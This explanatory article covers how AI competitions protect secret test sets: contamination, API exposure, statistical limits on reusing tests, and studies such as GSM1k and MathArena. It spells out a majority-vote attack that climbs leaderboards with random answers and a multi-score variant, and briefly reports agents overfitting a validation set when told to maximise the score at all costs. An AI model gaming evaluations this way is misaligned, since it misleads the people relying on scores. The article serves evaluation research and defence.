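# Public AI competitions with secret test sets that are replaced every round

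## How a competition with a new secret test each round works

In a public AI competition, an organiser sets a problem, anyone who accepts the rules may enter a model or a program, and scores on a common test decide the ranking. Kaggle, a contest platform owned by Google, has hosted such competitions for more than a decade. Organisers usually hide at least part of the test from entrants. Some write a new hidden test for every contest and use it only once.

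The reason for the extra work is that developers train language models on a large share of the public internet, so a question that once appeared online, or a close variant of it, may be in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can produce the right answer from memory, which makes its score poor evidence of how it would handle a new question. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an early case from March 2023, when Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, but none out of ten recent ones.

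### A competition with 100 items

Suppose an organiser writes 100 items, each a scored question, task or scenario. The organiser picks 40 at random for the public leaderboard, which everyone can watch while the competition runs. The other 60 determine the private leaderboard, which stays hidden until the end and decides the winners. A 40/60 split is ordinary. DrivenData's organisers wrote in *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?* that they generally use a third to a half of the test for the public ranking, though in that contest they computed the final score on the whole test. On Kaggle, entrants usually nominate two of their submissions for final scoring, according to Packt's handbook for competitors.

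The split matters because entrants can learn about hidden items from their scores. Suppose an entrant has 24 of the 40 public items right, which the leaderboard shows as 60%. If the entrant changes one answer, resubmits and sees the score rise to 62.5%, the new answer is correct. This is a leak even though nobody has published anything, because the entrant has learned a fact about a hidden item. An entrant who does this often enough ends up with a system tuned to those 40 items, which is called adaptive overfitting. The 60 private items give no such feedback until it is too late to use it.

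Hiding items from the running score makes scores less precise. If a model's true success rate is 60%, its score on 60 items will typically differ from that by about six points through luck alone, compared with about five points on all 100. Two entrants a few points apart on the private leaderboard may be equally good.

Once the winners are known, the organiser retires the 100 items, meaning they never count towards a score again, whether or not the organiser publishes them. It then writes 100 new ones. A round runs from writing the items to publishing the results.

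### One round from start to finish

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) gives the fullest description of such a round, modeled on school science olympiads. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial, but most parts of the design are already in use somewhere.

Cruz and Aji would begin a round with an open call for problems, each submitted with a scoring plan, a note on the data's source and an estimate of running costs. They would bar problem authors from entering models in the same round, since authors know their own problems.

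Reviewing test items exposes them to more people, sometimes many more. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. The team wrote more puzzles than it needed and tried them on 407 paid volunteers in a supervised conference room. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts. Reviewers then removed any puzzle that a program written for another puzzle would probably also solve. Several hundred members of the public therefore saw candidate puzzles before any model did, which is more people than the phrase "secret test" suggests. The risk of a leak is modest, since each session covered about 26 of the 1,848 grids being tested and people forget what they have seen.

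Next, the organisers seal the test set. In the Cruz and Aji scheme, a small committee bound by conflict-of-interest rules holds the items and the scoring code. It also publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change to the file. After this, only the committee and whoever runs its storage should be able to read the full set.

Entrants then submit their work and cannot change it afterwards, a rule called the submission freeze. An entrant with an open model submits the model itself in a package that the organisers can run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can only name a version and promise not to change it. The freeze must come before the committee shares any test item, and it is safest when the answers do not yet exist. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives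 the example of CAFA 5, in which 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers scored the entries months later against newly published findings.

After the freeze, every entry runs through one harness, the software that presents the items, enforces limits on time and tools, and scores the answers. Its operators can see the items, and so can anyone who controls the machine running a model. The harness's settings can matter as much as the model. In ARC Prize's official harness for its third, game-like test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* recounts that OpenAI reran the model through its own interface, which keeps that reasoning, and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize now reports results from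 a standard harness and a provider-designed one separately.

Each round ends with scoring and publication. Cruz and Aji want the rankings published first, then the items, scoring code and harness, so that outsiders can rerun everything. Anyone can then see the items, including whoever assembles the next training set, so the only sensible course is to retire them.

### Three other designs

Most AI tests do not use a new secret test set each round. Some are fixed and public, so anyone can download the questions and answers. Some are hidden, but the organisers reuse the same questions every year. Others continuously draw new questions from recent material such as news articles or papers.

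| Design | Secrecy | Comparability over time | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public test | None after release | Same items every year, but contamination can inflate later scores | Anyone can rerun it |
| Hidden test reused for years | Good at first, then weaker with every score and every remote run | Same items, with slower erosion | Outsiders depend on the organiser's word |
| Test refreshed continuously | Partial, since the source material is often online already | Weak, since the mix of items keeps moving | Good for older items after release |
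| New sealed test each round | Strong until scoring | Weak without statistical adjustment | Good after the round, if the organiser publishes |

The first ARC-AGI test shows the risk of reusing a hidden test set. Its organisers used the same 100 private items in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those items over that time, and they give this as one reason for building a successor. Secrecy also made faults take longer to find. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private items, but a later analysis that pooled all that year's entries found that 49% of the items had been solved by at least one team, mostly through brute-force search. If the items had been public, outsiders could have looked for that weakness themselves.

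Some benchmarks refresh their questions continuously. LiveBench, a widely used example, adds questions from recent sources and holds back the newest ones. Sculley and colleagues object that any material already on the internet, however recent, could be a source of leaks, and that organisers who change the test often must take care not to change the standard for success.

A competition can also generate each round's test automatically from recent material. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) build a new test every six months from recent preprints. A program turns passages into questions in which a model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones or identify the passage that comes next. They use each test once, publish it and mark it as expired. When they generated the test 32 times from the same articles, the scores of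 one small model, Llama 3 8B, had a standard deviation below one point. This is reassuring about the generator, but it doesn't show whether a test from this year's articles is as hard as one from last year's. The objection about public source material also applies here.

The main weakness of replacing the questions every round is that scores become hard to compare across rounds. If the winner scores 60% in one round and 70% in the next, either the models improved or the questions got easier. Chollet and colleagues used their human trials to balance the public, semi-private and private parts of ARC-AGI-2, so that average human accuracy differed by only one percentage point between them. An organiser could in principle match successive rounds in the same way, but would have to recruit people every time. Exam boards use a statistical adjustment called equating, but it often relies on repeating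 a few questions across test forms, which a single-use rule forbids.

### Why a remote call exposes an item

Many of the strongest models are available only through an API, which lets customers send text to the company's servers and get the model's answer back. To test such a model, the harness has to send it the full text of every item. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it. The company then has a readable copy, which may be logged and could later end up in a training set. The organiser keeps the answer key, but this gives only limited protection, because a developer who has the questions can pay an expert to answer them.

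Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose candidates have limited memories and rarely spread what they saw. Sculley and colleagues propose the strictest rule, which treats a test as leaked once it has been shared online or "sent over the wire" to a model. By that standard, many tests labelled "private" have already leaked. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) keep the language items in *M-GATE* private to resist contamination and have run more than 50 models on them. Sculley and colleagues' rule would count those items as leaked if even one of the models ran on its developer's servers.

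Contracts reduce the exposure of test items sent to AI companies. Under its standard terms, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except when it keeps them to meet legal duties or enforce its usage policy (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, but it still calls the items it sends to companies "semi-private" and reserves a separate private set for its prize competition.

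Those contracts can change between rounds, and a change in a provider's security policy can stop an independent test from taking place. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, including the new Claude Fable 5, so that it could look for patterns of misuse across many requests. ARC Prize then declined to run its hidden test on Fable 5, as DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports, and other evaluators held back proprietary prompts. Customers with no interest in benchmarks also objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. ARC Prize's *Results* now include Fable 5 scores on its first two tests.

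Organisers have found two ways to avoid relying on such promises, and each has a drawback. The first is to run every entry on machines with no network connection, as Kaggle does in its code competitions. The test items stay on those machines, but models available only through an API can't take part, so the contest may miss the systems people most want measured. In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, the best offline entry scored 24% on the private set, while the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at about eleven times the cost per item.

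The other way is to assume that the provider keeps everything. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, by default admits a model only if its developer's systems are receiving the items for the first time, and greys out any exception. Read strictly, that rule gives each developer one attempt per test, so a company's next model needs new items. Retiring each test after a single use applies the same limit to all entrants at once. They all receive the items in the same short window after the freeze, and the contents of the provider's logs no longer matter because the items won't be used again.

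During the window, however, a company that sees the items arrive could in principle route them to a different system or have a person answer them. Cruz and Aji concede that promises about the model version cannot reveal this. They would report results for company-hosted models separately, in a lower tier of assurance.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether replacing a hidden test every round is worthwhile depends first on how fast the test wears out. If a test is still useful after thousands of scored submissions, replacing it every round wastes good questions. A test can also wear out without leaking, because it cannot rank the best models once they all score 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the top official score rose from about 30% in late July 2026 to 99.95% in early September, though part of that jump may reflect the change in harnesses.

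The organiser also has to be able to afford a new test set each round. Chollet and colleagues paid their volunteers $115 to $150 a session, so 515 sessions cost roughly $59,000 to $77,000, not counting bonuses or salaries for writing the puzzles. The organiser of a yearly contest would have to pay a similar amount every year. Outsiders also need a reason to trust the scores, because they cannot see the questions and the organiser may take money from the companies it ranks.

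These answers may change for safety tests. A safety item might be a request for help with a cyberattack, and publishing it after the round could help an attacker. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of such material or redacting parts of it. Remote access is also harder, because Anthropic's zero-retention agreements make an exception for combating misuse. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts that automated systems flag as potentially harmful are the ones that staff may read and that the company may keep beyond the 30-day limit. Those systems are likely to flag realistic safety items, so the items that most need secrecy are the most likely to end up in a company's files.

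## How many times a hidden test can be reused: the statistical theory

A score on a hidden test uses the n problems in the test to estimate how often a model would succeed on all problems of that kind. Statistical theory describes how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate, and how this error grows as the test is reused. The size of the error depends mostly on whether entrants choose their submissions before or after they see any scores.

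### Submissions fixed in advance

Suppose a model's true success rate is p, each of the n test items is an independent draw from one large population, and the harness marks every answer right or wrong. The standard error of the score is then √(p(1−p)/n). For the 60 private items in the earlier example, with p = 0.6, this is √(0.24/60), or about six percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

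That formula covers one submission. For k submissions, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that one score misses the truth by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that any of k scores misses by that much is at most k times that bound. Setting this total to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k)/(2n)). Because k is inside a logarithm, the guaranteed error grows slowly as submissions increase. On 4,000 items it is 2.1 points for one submission, 3.6 points for a thousand and 4.7 points for a million.

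The items must be independent draws, so ten variants of one puzzle count as far fewer than ten items. Entrants must also have chosen all k submissions without any information about the hidden items. A live leaderboard violates that condition as soon as someone uses a score to choose a later submission.

### Luck at the top of a large field

Even without a live leaderboard, the winning score is usually too high, because the entry that comes first has probably been lucky as well as good. The size of the error depends on the kind of luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

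All entrants face the same questions, so an easy set raises most scores together. When Blum and Hardt repeatedly split the private items of a Kaggle contest in half, the top 50 scores mostly rose and fell together. Comparing two entrants item by item is therefore more precise than comparing each with an outside standard. The choice of questions still affects the comparison, because a test heavy in geometry favours models that are good at geometry, and rerunning the models can't fix that. In the same contest, item-by-item comparison on 8,400 private items could reliably separate the public leader from only two of the next nine entries.

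Prediction noise is independent across entrants, and it inflates the highest scores. Suppose 200 equally good entrants have scores that vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 problems. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 5.5 problems above its true level. Doubling the number of entrants to 400 raises this to only 5.9, the same slow logarithmic growth as before.

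When many teams enter, the best entry can also lose by chance. If one entrant is truly three problems better than each of 199 equal rivals, it wins only about one time in eight. Averaging four runs of every entry halves the standard deviation of each entry's score, cuts the inflation in the winner's score to 2.7 problems and raises the better entrant's chance of winning to about 60%. Writing new problems doesn't reduce the effect of chance, so a contest with many teams and few problems, such as the third AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, has to deal with it even if its problems stay secret.

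### Winning with random answers

Once entrants can react to scores, they can climb a leaderboard with no ability at all. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test of yes/no questions:

1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Discard every sheet that scores below one half.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

In the simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 labels determined the public leaderboard. A random answer sheet gets about 2,000 of those right, with a standard deviation of 32. Sheets in the better half average about 2,025, or 50.6% correct. After 1,000 submissions the entrant has about 500 such sheets, and their majority vote is about 61% correct, by a normal approximation. On the other 8,000 items the majority vote still scores 50%, because the entrant has learned nothing about them.

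Blum and Hardt prove that the gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where the error for fixed submissions grows only as √(log k/n). For 4,000 public items the two compare like this:

| Submissions | Guaranteed error if all are fixed in advance | Expected gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 11 points |
| 4,000 | 3.9 points | 21 points |

Small tests can be gamed with far fewer submissions. On a public leaderboard with 40 yes/no items, 40 random submissions are enough to reach a score of about 70%. Rounding the scores slightly doesn't prevent this, because the proof still holds when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points on 4,000 items.

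Questions with many possible answers are harder to attack. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that with m possible answers the worst-case bias shrinks by a factor of roughly √m, as long as there are few submissions relative to test items. An entrant who guesses at random learns almost nothing when the answer is a five-digit number. An attacker can get round this by mixing answers from real models instead of guessing. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) sent each question at random to one of two language models, scored many of these mixtures, and combined them by majority vote.

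### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence is to limit what the leaderboard reveals about each score. The organiser sets a margin before the contest, say two points, and scores each submission privately. The leaderboard changes only if a submission beats the team's last reported score by more than the margin, and it then shows the new score rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. For example, a team at 60% whose next entry scores 61.4% still sees 60%. If the entry after that scores 62.6%, the team sees 62% and must then beat 64% for its displayed score to change again.

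The margin protects the test by leaving relatively few possible histories of replies. With a two-point margin, a team's reported score can rise at most about 50 times, and every other reply repeats the previous one. If the team's method is fixed, each history leads to one particular next submission, so every submission the team could make is on a list that exists before anyone draws the test. The bound for fixed submissions then applies to the whole list.

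With the margin tuned to the test size n, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it again depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions k. This bound applies only to the best score so far, not to the score of each submission. No method can achieve an error of lower order than √(log k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4).

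The original guarantee is weak. For 1,000 submissions on 4,000 items, the theorem allows an error above 20 points even with the best choice of margin, which is more than the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The case for the Ladder therefore rests more on simulations. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder gained no more than expected by chance from that many random answer sheets. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a different simulated attack, with 8,000 queries against 200 items. It succeeded in all 20 runs against a leaderboard that released plain scores and in none against the Ladder. With 3,200 or more items, it also failed against plain scores.

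A stricter version, in Bertran, Roth and Wu's *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), gives tighter guarantees by telling the entrant only whether a submission improved on the best so far. With 5,000 items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 40 public items, the same formula gives 27 and 53 points, so the guarantee is useless for a test that small. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that modify themselves and check each change on a fixed benchmark. The agent learns only whether the change passed, and the method divides its allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions.

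Entrants lose information about small gains. A team that improves by one point under a two-point margin sees no change and may drop a good idea. This seems to matter less than one might expect. Bertran and colleagues gave research agents built on Anthropic's Claude either full scores or the one-bit reply on eight datasets, and the agents given one bit did as well or better. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions from the Kaggle contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, and the top ten barely changed. The rerun is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but it can't show that the Ladder helps, because there had been little overfitting in that contest.

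Entrants with several accounts weaken the Ladder, because each account gets its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require a test ten times as large.

A hidden test is harder to protect when the leaderboard reports several scores at once. An entry can then set a record on coding, on cost or on any weighting of the two, so far more submissions get an informative reply. Allouah and Duchi prove that the test size needed to track the best entry under every weighting rises from order log k to order √k once the number of criteria reaches order log k. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. When the leaderboard released task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task, the attacker took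 a first place that vanished on held-out items in 95% of trials. When it released only new overall records, this still happened in 49%. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a contest would normally allow. But the proof applies to any test with many scores, including safety tests that report a separate result for each kind of harm, as many do.

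### The reusable holdout: adding noise

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed their method for data analysts who keep returning to the same reserved data. In a competition it would work like this:

1. The organiser scores an entry on open practice items and on the hidden items.
2. If the two scores agree to within a threshold, which itself varies slightly at random, the entrant gets back the practice score. All the entrant learns is that it holds up.
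3. If they disagree, the entrant gets the hidden score plus some random noise, and the organiser deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, an entry that scores 71% on the practice items and 69% on the hidden items gets the reply 71%. If it scores 58% on the hidden items, the reply is 58% with some random noise added. The noise is large enough that no single hidden item has much influence on any reply. This property, called differential privacy, stops the entrant from fitting the entry to the hidden items.

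The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer lies within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 practice records and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. When an analyst used the hidden records both to check which attributes to keep and to score the result, the reported accuracy was above 63%. With the reusable holdout, the overfitting disappeared.

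However, that experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and the proof also requires more hidden items than any competition could supply. With 1,000 questions, a budget of ten disagreements, a five-point tolerance and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 70 million.

The drawback for entrants is that they get noisy replies and risk being cut off. The practice items must also be about as hard as the hidden ones. If they are easier, or if models have memorised them, honest entries will use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that any other estimate can replace the practice score, so an organiser could ask entrants to predict their own results.

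### Why ordinary entrants do less damage

All these bounds describe the worst case, and few entrants submit random answers. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests, and their results are discussed in the next section. Van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the textbook rule against using test data to choose training settings, for several image and language tasks. Scores went up, but often by less than the variation from other sources of noise, and the ranking of the models stayed essentially the same.

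There are several compatible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity of competing models. If they mostly make the same mistakes, a thousand submissions carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are simple. They had one AI agent develop a model using test feedback, compressed its approach into a 32-token note, and gave the note to a new agent with no access to the feedback. The second agent largely matched the first, so little of the performance can have come from quirks of the test.

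None of this protects an organiser against an entrant who wants to cheat, and prize money gives people a reason to try.

### When to retire the items

With exact scores on yes/no items, the majority-vote attack gains about 0.22·√(k/n) from k submissions on n items. To keep that gain below two percentage points, a 4,000-item test can allow each entrant about 30 submissions, and a 100-item test can allow none. The first ARC-AGI test gave out about 10,000 scores on 100 items, far more than these bounds allow. The bounds therefore can't rule out overfitting on that test, but they don't show that it happened, since the scores went to many separate teams.

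Hiding all scores until the end protects the current round but not the next one, because the attack has only two stages and they can be a year apart. If an organiser publishes the scores and code of 1,000 entries and then reuses the test items, the next year's entrants can combine the better programs by majority vote. Many would do so innocently, since combining good models is standard practice.

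It is safest to use each item in only one round. If an organiser divides n items into r batches and uses one batch per round, the error in each round is of order √(r·log k/n), whatever entrants do with the earlier results. Creating a new sealed test every round is the same scheme, with the batches written one at a time. This scheme needs more items than the Ladder, but it requires no assumptions about accounts or the number of criteria.

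An organiser could probably use the same hidden set for several rounds if it has thousands of items, runs every entry offline, can enforce one account per team and limits feedback to a single overall score. Few language-model competitions meet all of these conditions, mainly because good items are expensive and many entries have to run remotely.

Remote access is the more serious obstacle. Every bound in this section assumes that hidden items can influence a submission only through the scores the organiser reports. That assumption fails if a developer has logged the items or trained a model on them. Once a developer may have kept the items, reusing them isn't safe, even if the leaderboard reveals nothing. The answer key to n yes/no questions contains n bits, and counting all possible keys the way Bertran and colleagues count possible replies gives an error bound of at least 59 points, however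 many items there are. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

### Hardt on what benchmarks can support

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote several of these results, thinks benchmarks have worked better than the theory gave reason to expect. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their main scientific value is in ranking models, not in the scores. Image classifiers that did better on ImageNet, the field's central test in the 2010s, also did better elsewhere. When researchers trained the same designs from scratch on a deliberately different and messier dataset, the designs ranked in the same order. Their accuracies, however, differed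 even between similar datasets.

Hardt is less confident about language models, because nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, and a worse model may simply have "crammed better for the test". *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that such preparation distorts comparisons even when no test item has leaked, since developers can legitimately train on the same kind of question. New secret items don't solve that problem. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test, which an organiser can't do with a model it can only query. He also warns that rankings averaged over many tasks are fragile enough that adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his current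 view, which is that benchmarking is "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

If Hardt is right about rankings, testing for safety is harder than judging a prize contest. A contest only has to identify the best entry, but someone deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know whether its failure rate is below some limit. Absolute numbers like this carry over less well from one test to another than rankings do.

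## What comparisons of reused, private and fresh tests show

The bounds in the last section cover the worst case. To see what usually happens, researchers compare scores on a heavily reused test with scores on one that nobody has tuned for. Two such studies from 2019 found far less damage than the bounds allow. Both came before large language models, and later evidence is more mixed.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

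In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues collected results from 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If entrants had fitted their models to the public items, public scores would be higher than private ones.

In 29 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within about two points, and it favoured the private items about as often as the public ones. The other five contests had obvious faults. The organisers of one confirmed that its split wasn't properly random, and the other four had very little test data, such as a public set of 90 items or recordings from only seven people.

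The results of a contest on recognising spoken words were far from the worst case. The contest drew 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public items. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack could turn random guesses into a score above 90% on a yes/no test of the same size. But the top tenth of the real entries did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

A finer analysis found possible traces of overfitting. In three of the four biggest contests, more entries had unusually large gaps than a random split would produce. These gaps were most common among the top entries, but the effect was only about one point.

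Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. The first ARC-AGI test had 100. Entrants can more easily work out which items are public on small tests, so the finding of little overfitting on Kaggle may not apply to contests with a hundred hand-written puzzles.

### A rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had been tuning their models on for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new test images, using photographs from the same website and period as the originals and giving paid workers nearly the same instructions. They made 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

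Every model was less accurate on the new test images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance accounts for only about one point with tests this large. The rest had to come from overfitting to the old test images or from the new ones being harder.

The order of the models barely changed on the new tests, and the newest models lost the least accuracy. Overfitting should have hurt them most, since researchers had developed them after the most tuning. On ImageNet, a model's new score was roughly 1.11 times its old score minus 20.2 points, so a model that was ten points ahead on the old test was about eleven ahead on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69.

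The team then showed how much the choice of images matters. Workers had looked at grids of photographs and picked those that showed a given object, and the share of workers who picked an image is a rough measure of how obvious it is. The team built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled images:

| Images chosen for each category | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in model accuracy |
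|---|---|---|
| Same spread of shares as in the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any image that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that most workers picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 14-point spread between these versions is about as wide as the range among all the study's networks newer than AlexNet, the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. An organiser who writes a new test every round can expect similar shifts even after careful matching.

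Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reuse had caused every model to lose the same number of points, comparing old and new models would not reveal it. The Kaggle study doesn't have this problem, because a random split makes the public and private items about equally hard.

### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

In both 2019 studies, reusing a test could do harm mainly through the scores that people saw. A language model can also be trained on the answers themselves. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems, has been public since OpenAI released it in 2021, and by mid-2024 the top models scored above 95% on it. To find out how much of this came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write a new test of the same kind, GSM1k, without help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

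Most of the work went into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Writers produced 2,108 problems with the same spread of solution steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After further checks, the team removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205 problems.

The new problems seem to have matched the old ones from GSM8K well. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both.

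The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. A score near 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gap of a point or two means little for any single model, but an 8-point drop is much larger than that error.

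Memorization explains part of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops on the new test, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may come from training on similar problems.

The lack of a drop among the leading models doesn't prove that they had never seen the test. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so the researchers suspect that the model had become good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without relying on memorized answers. If so, contamination matters most on problems a model can't yet solve unaided, and a test of school arithmetic provides little evidence about those.

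GSM1k was also at risk of exposure, because the team had to send every test problem to the companies whose models it tested. The team kept a few finished problems out of the test so that it could later check for leaks. It also committed to retiring the test by publishing everything in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

### New contest problems each year

Writing a matched copy is slow. *MathArena* (2025) instead uses student mathematics contests, which need new problems every year anyway. It covers 30 models and 149 problems from five 2025 contests, and flags any model that came out after the contest.

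To look for contamination, the paper compares models' 2025 scores with their scores on the previous year's problems in two contests, AIME (a well-known qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad) and HMMT (a harder and less prominent tournament). Since one year's problems may be easier than the next, it uses human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. If the score needed to be in the top 1% of contestants was five points higher in 2024, a model at that level should also have scored about five points higher that year.

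Most models did better on AIME 2024 than this predicts, by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, beat the prediction by nearly 60%. The excess on HMMT was much smaller, as one would expect if the models had trained on AIME 2024 but mostly not on HMMT.

The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. AIME had only 30 problems in each year, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about eight points, and the difference between two years' scores has a standard error of about twelve. Testing many models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all answered the same problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, nearly every model would land above the line. CIFAR-10 provides some precedent, since people did about equally well on the old and new images, while models' scores differed widely between the two sets. The small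 gap on HMMT makes contamination the more likely explanation for AIME, but doesn't rule out a difference in the problems.

Problems written for a new competition can also closely resemble older ones. An online search turned up close versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. These problems were mostly easy, and *MathArena* reports that they didn't affect the overall results. Still, anyone who writes a sealed test should first search for older versions of its problems.

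### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

A test also stops being useful when the best scores bunch together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation in 60 text benchmarks and looked for features that protect against it. For each benchmark they took the five best scores and calculated an index:

1. Estimate the standard error of each score s as √(s(1−s)/√n), where n is the number of items.
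2. Divide the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap. Call the result R.
3. The index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The standard error of that gap is 3.4 points under the formula, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if the index is 0.7 or more and very high if it is 0.9 or more. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

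That count depends heavily on step 1. The usual formula divides by n, but the researchers divided by √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate. As a result, a 500-item test is treated as if it had 22 items. With the usual formula, the standard error for MATH-500 is 0.7 points and its index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. When the researchers applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so comparisons of which benchmarks are more saturated are more reliable than the claim that half of them are saturated.

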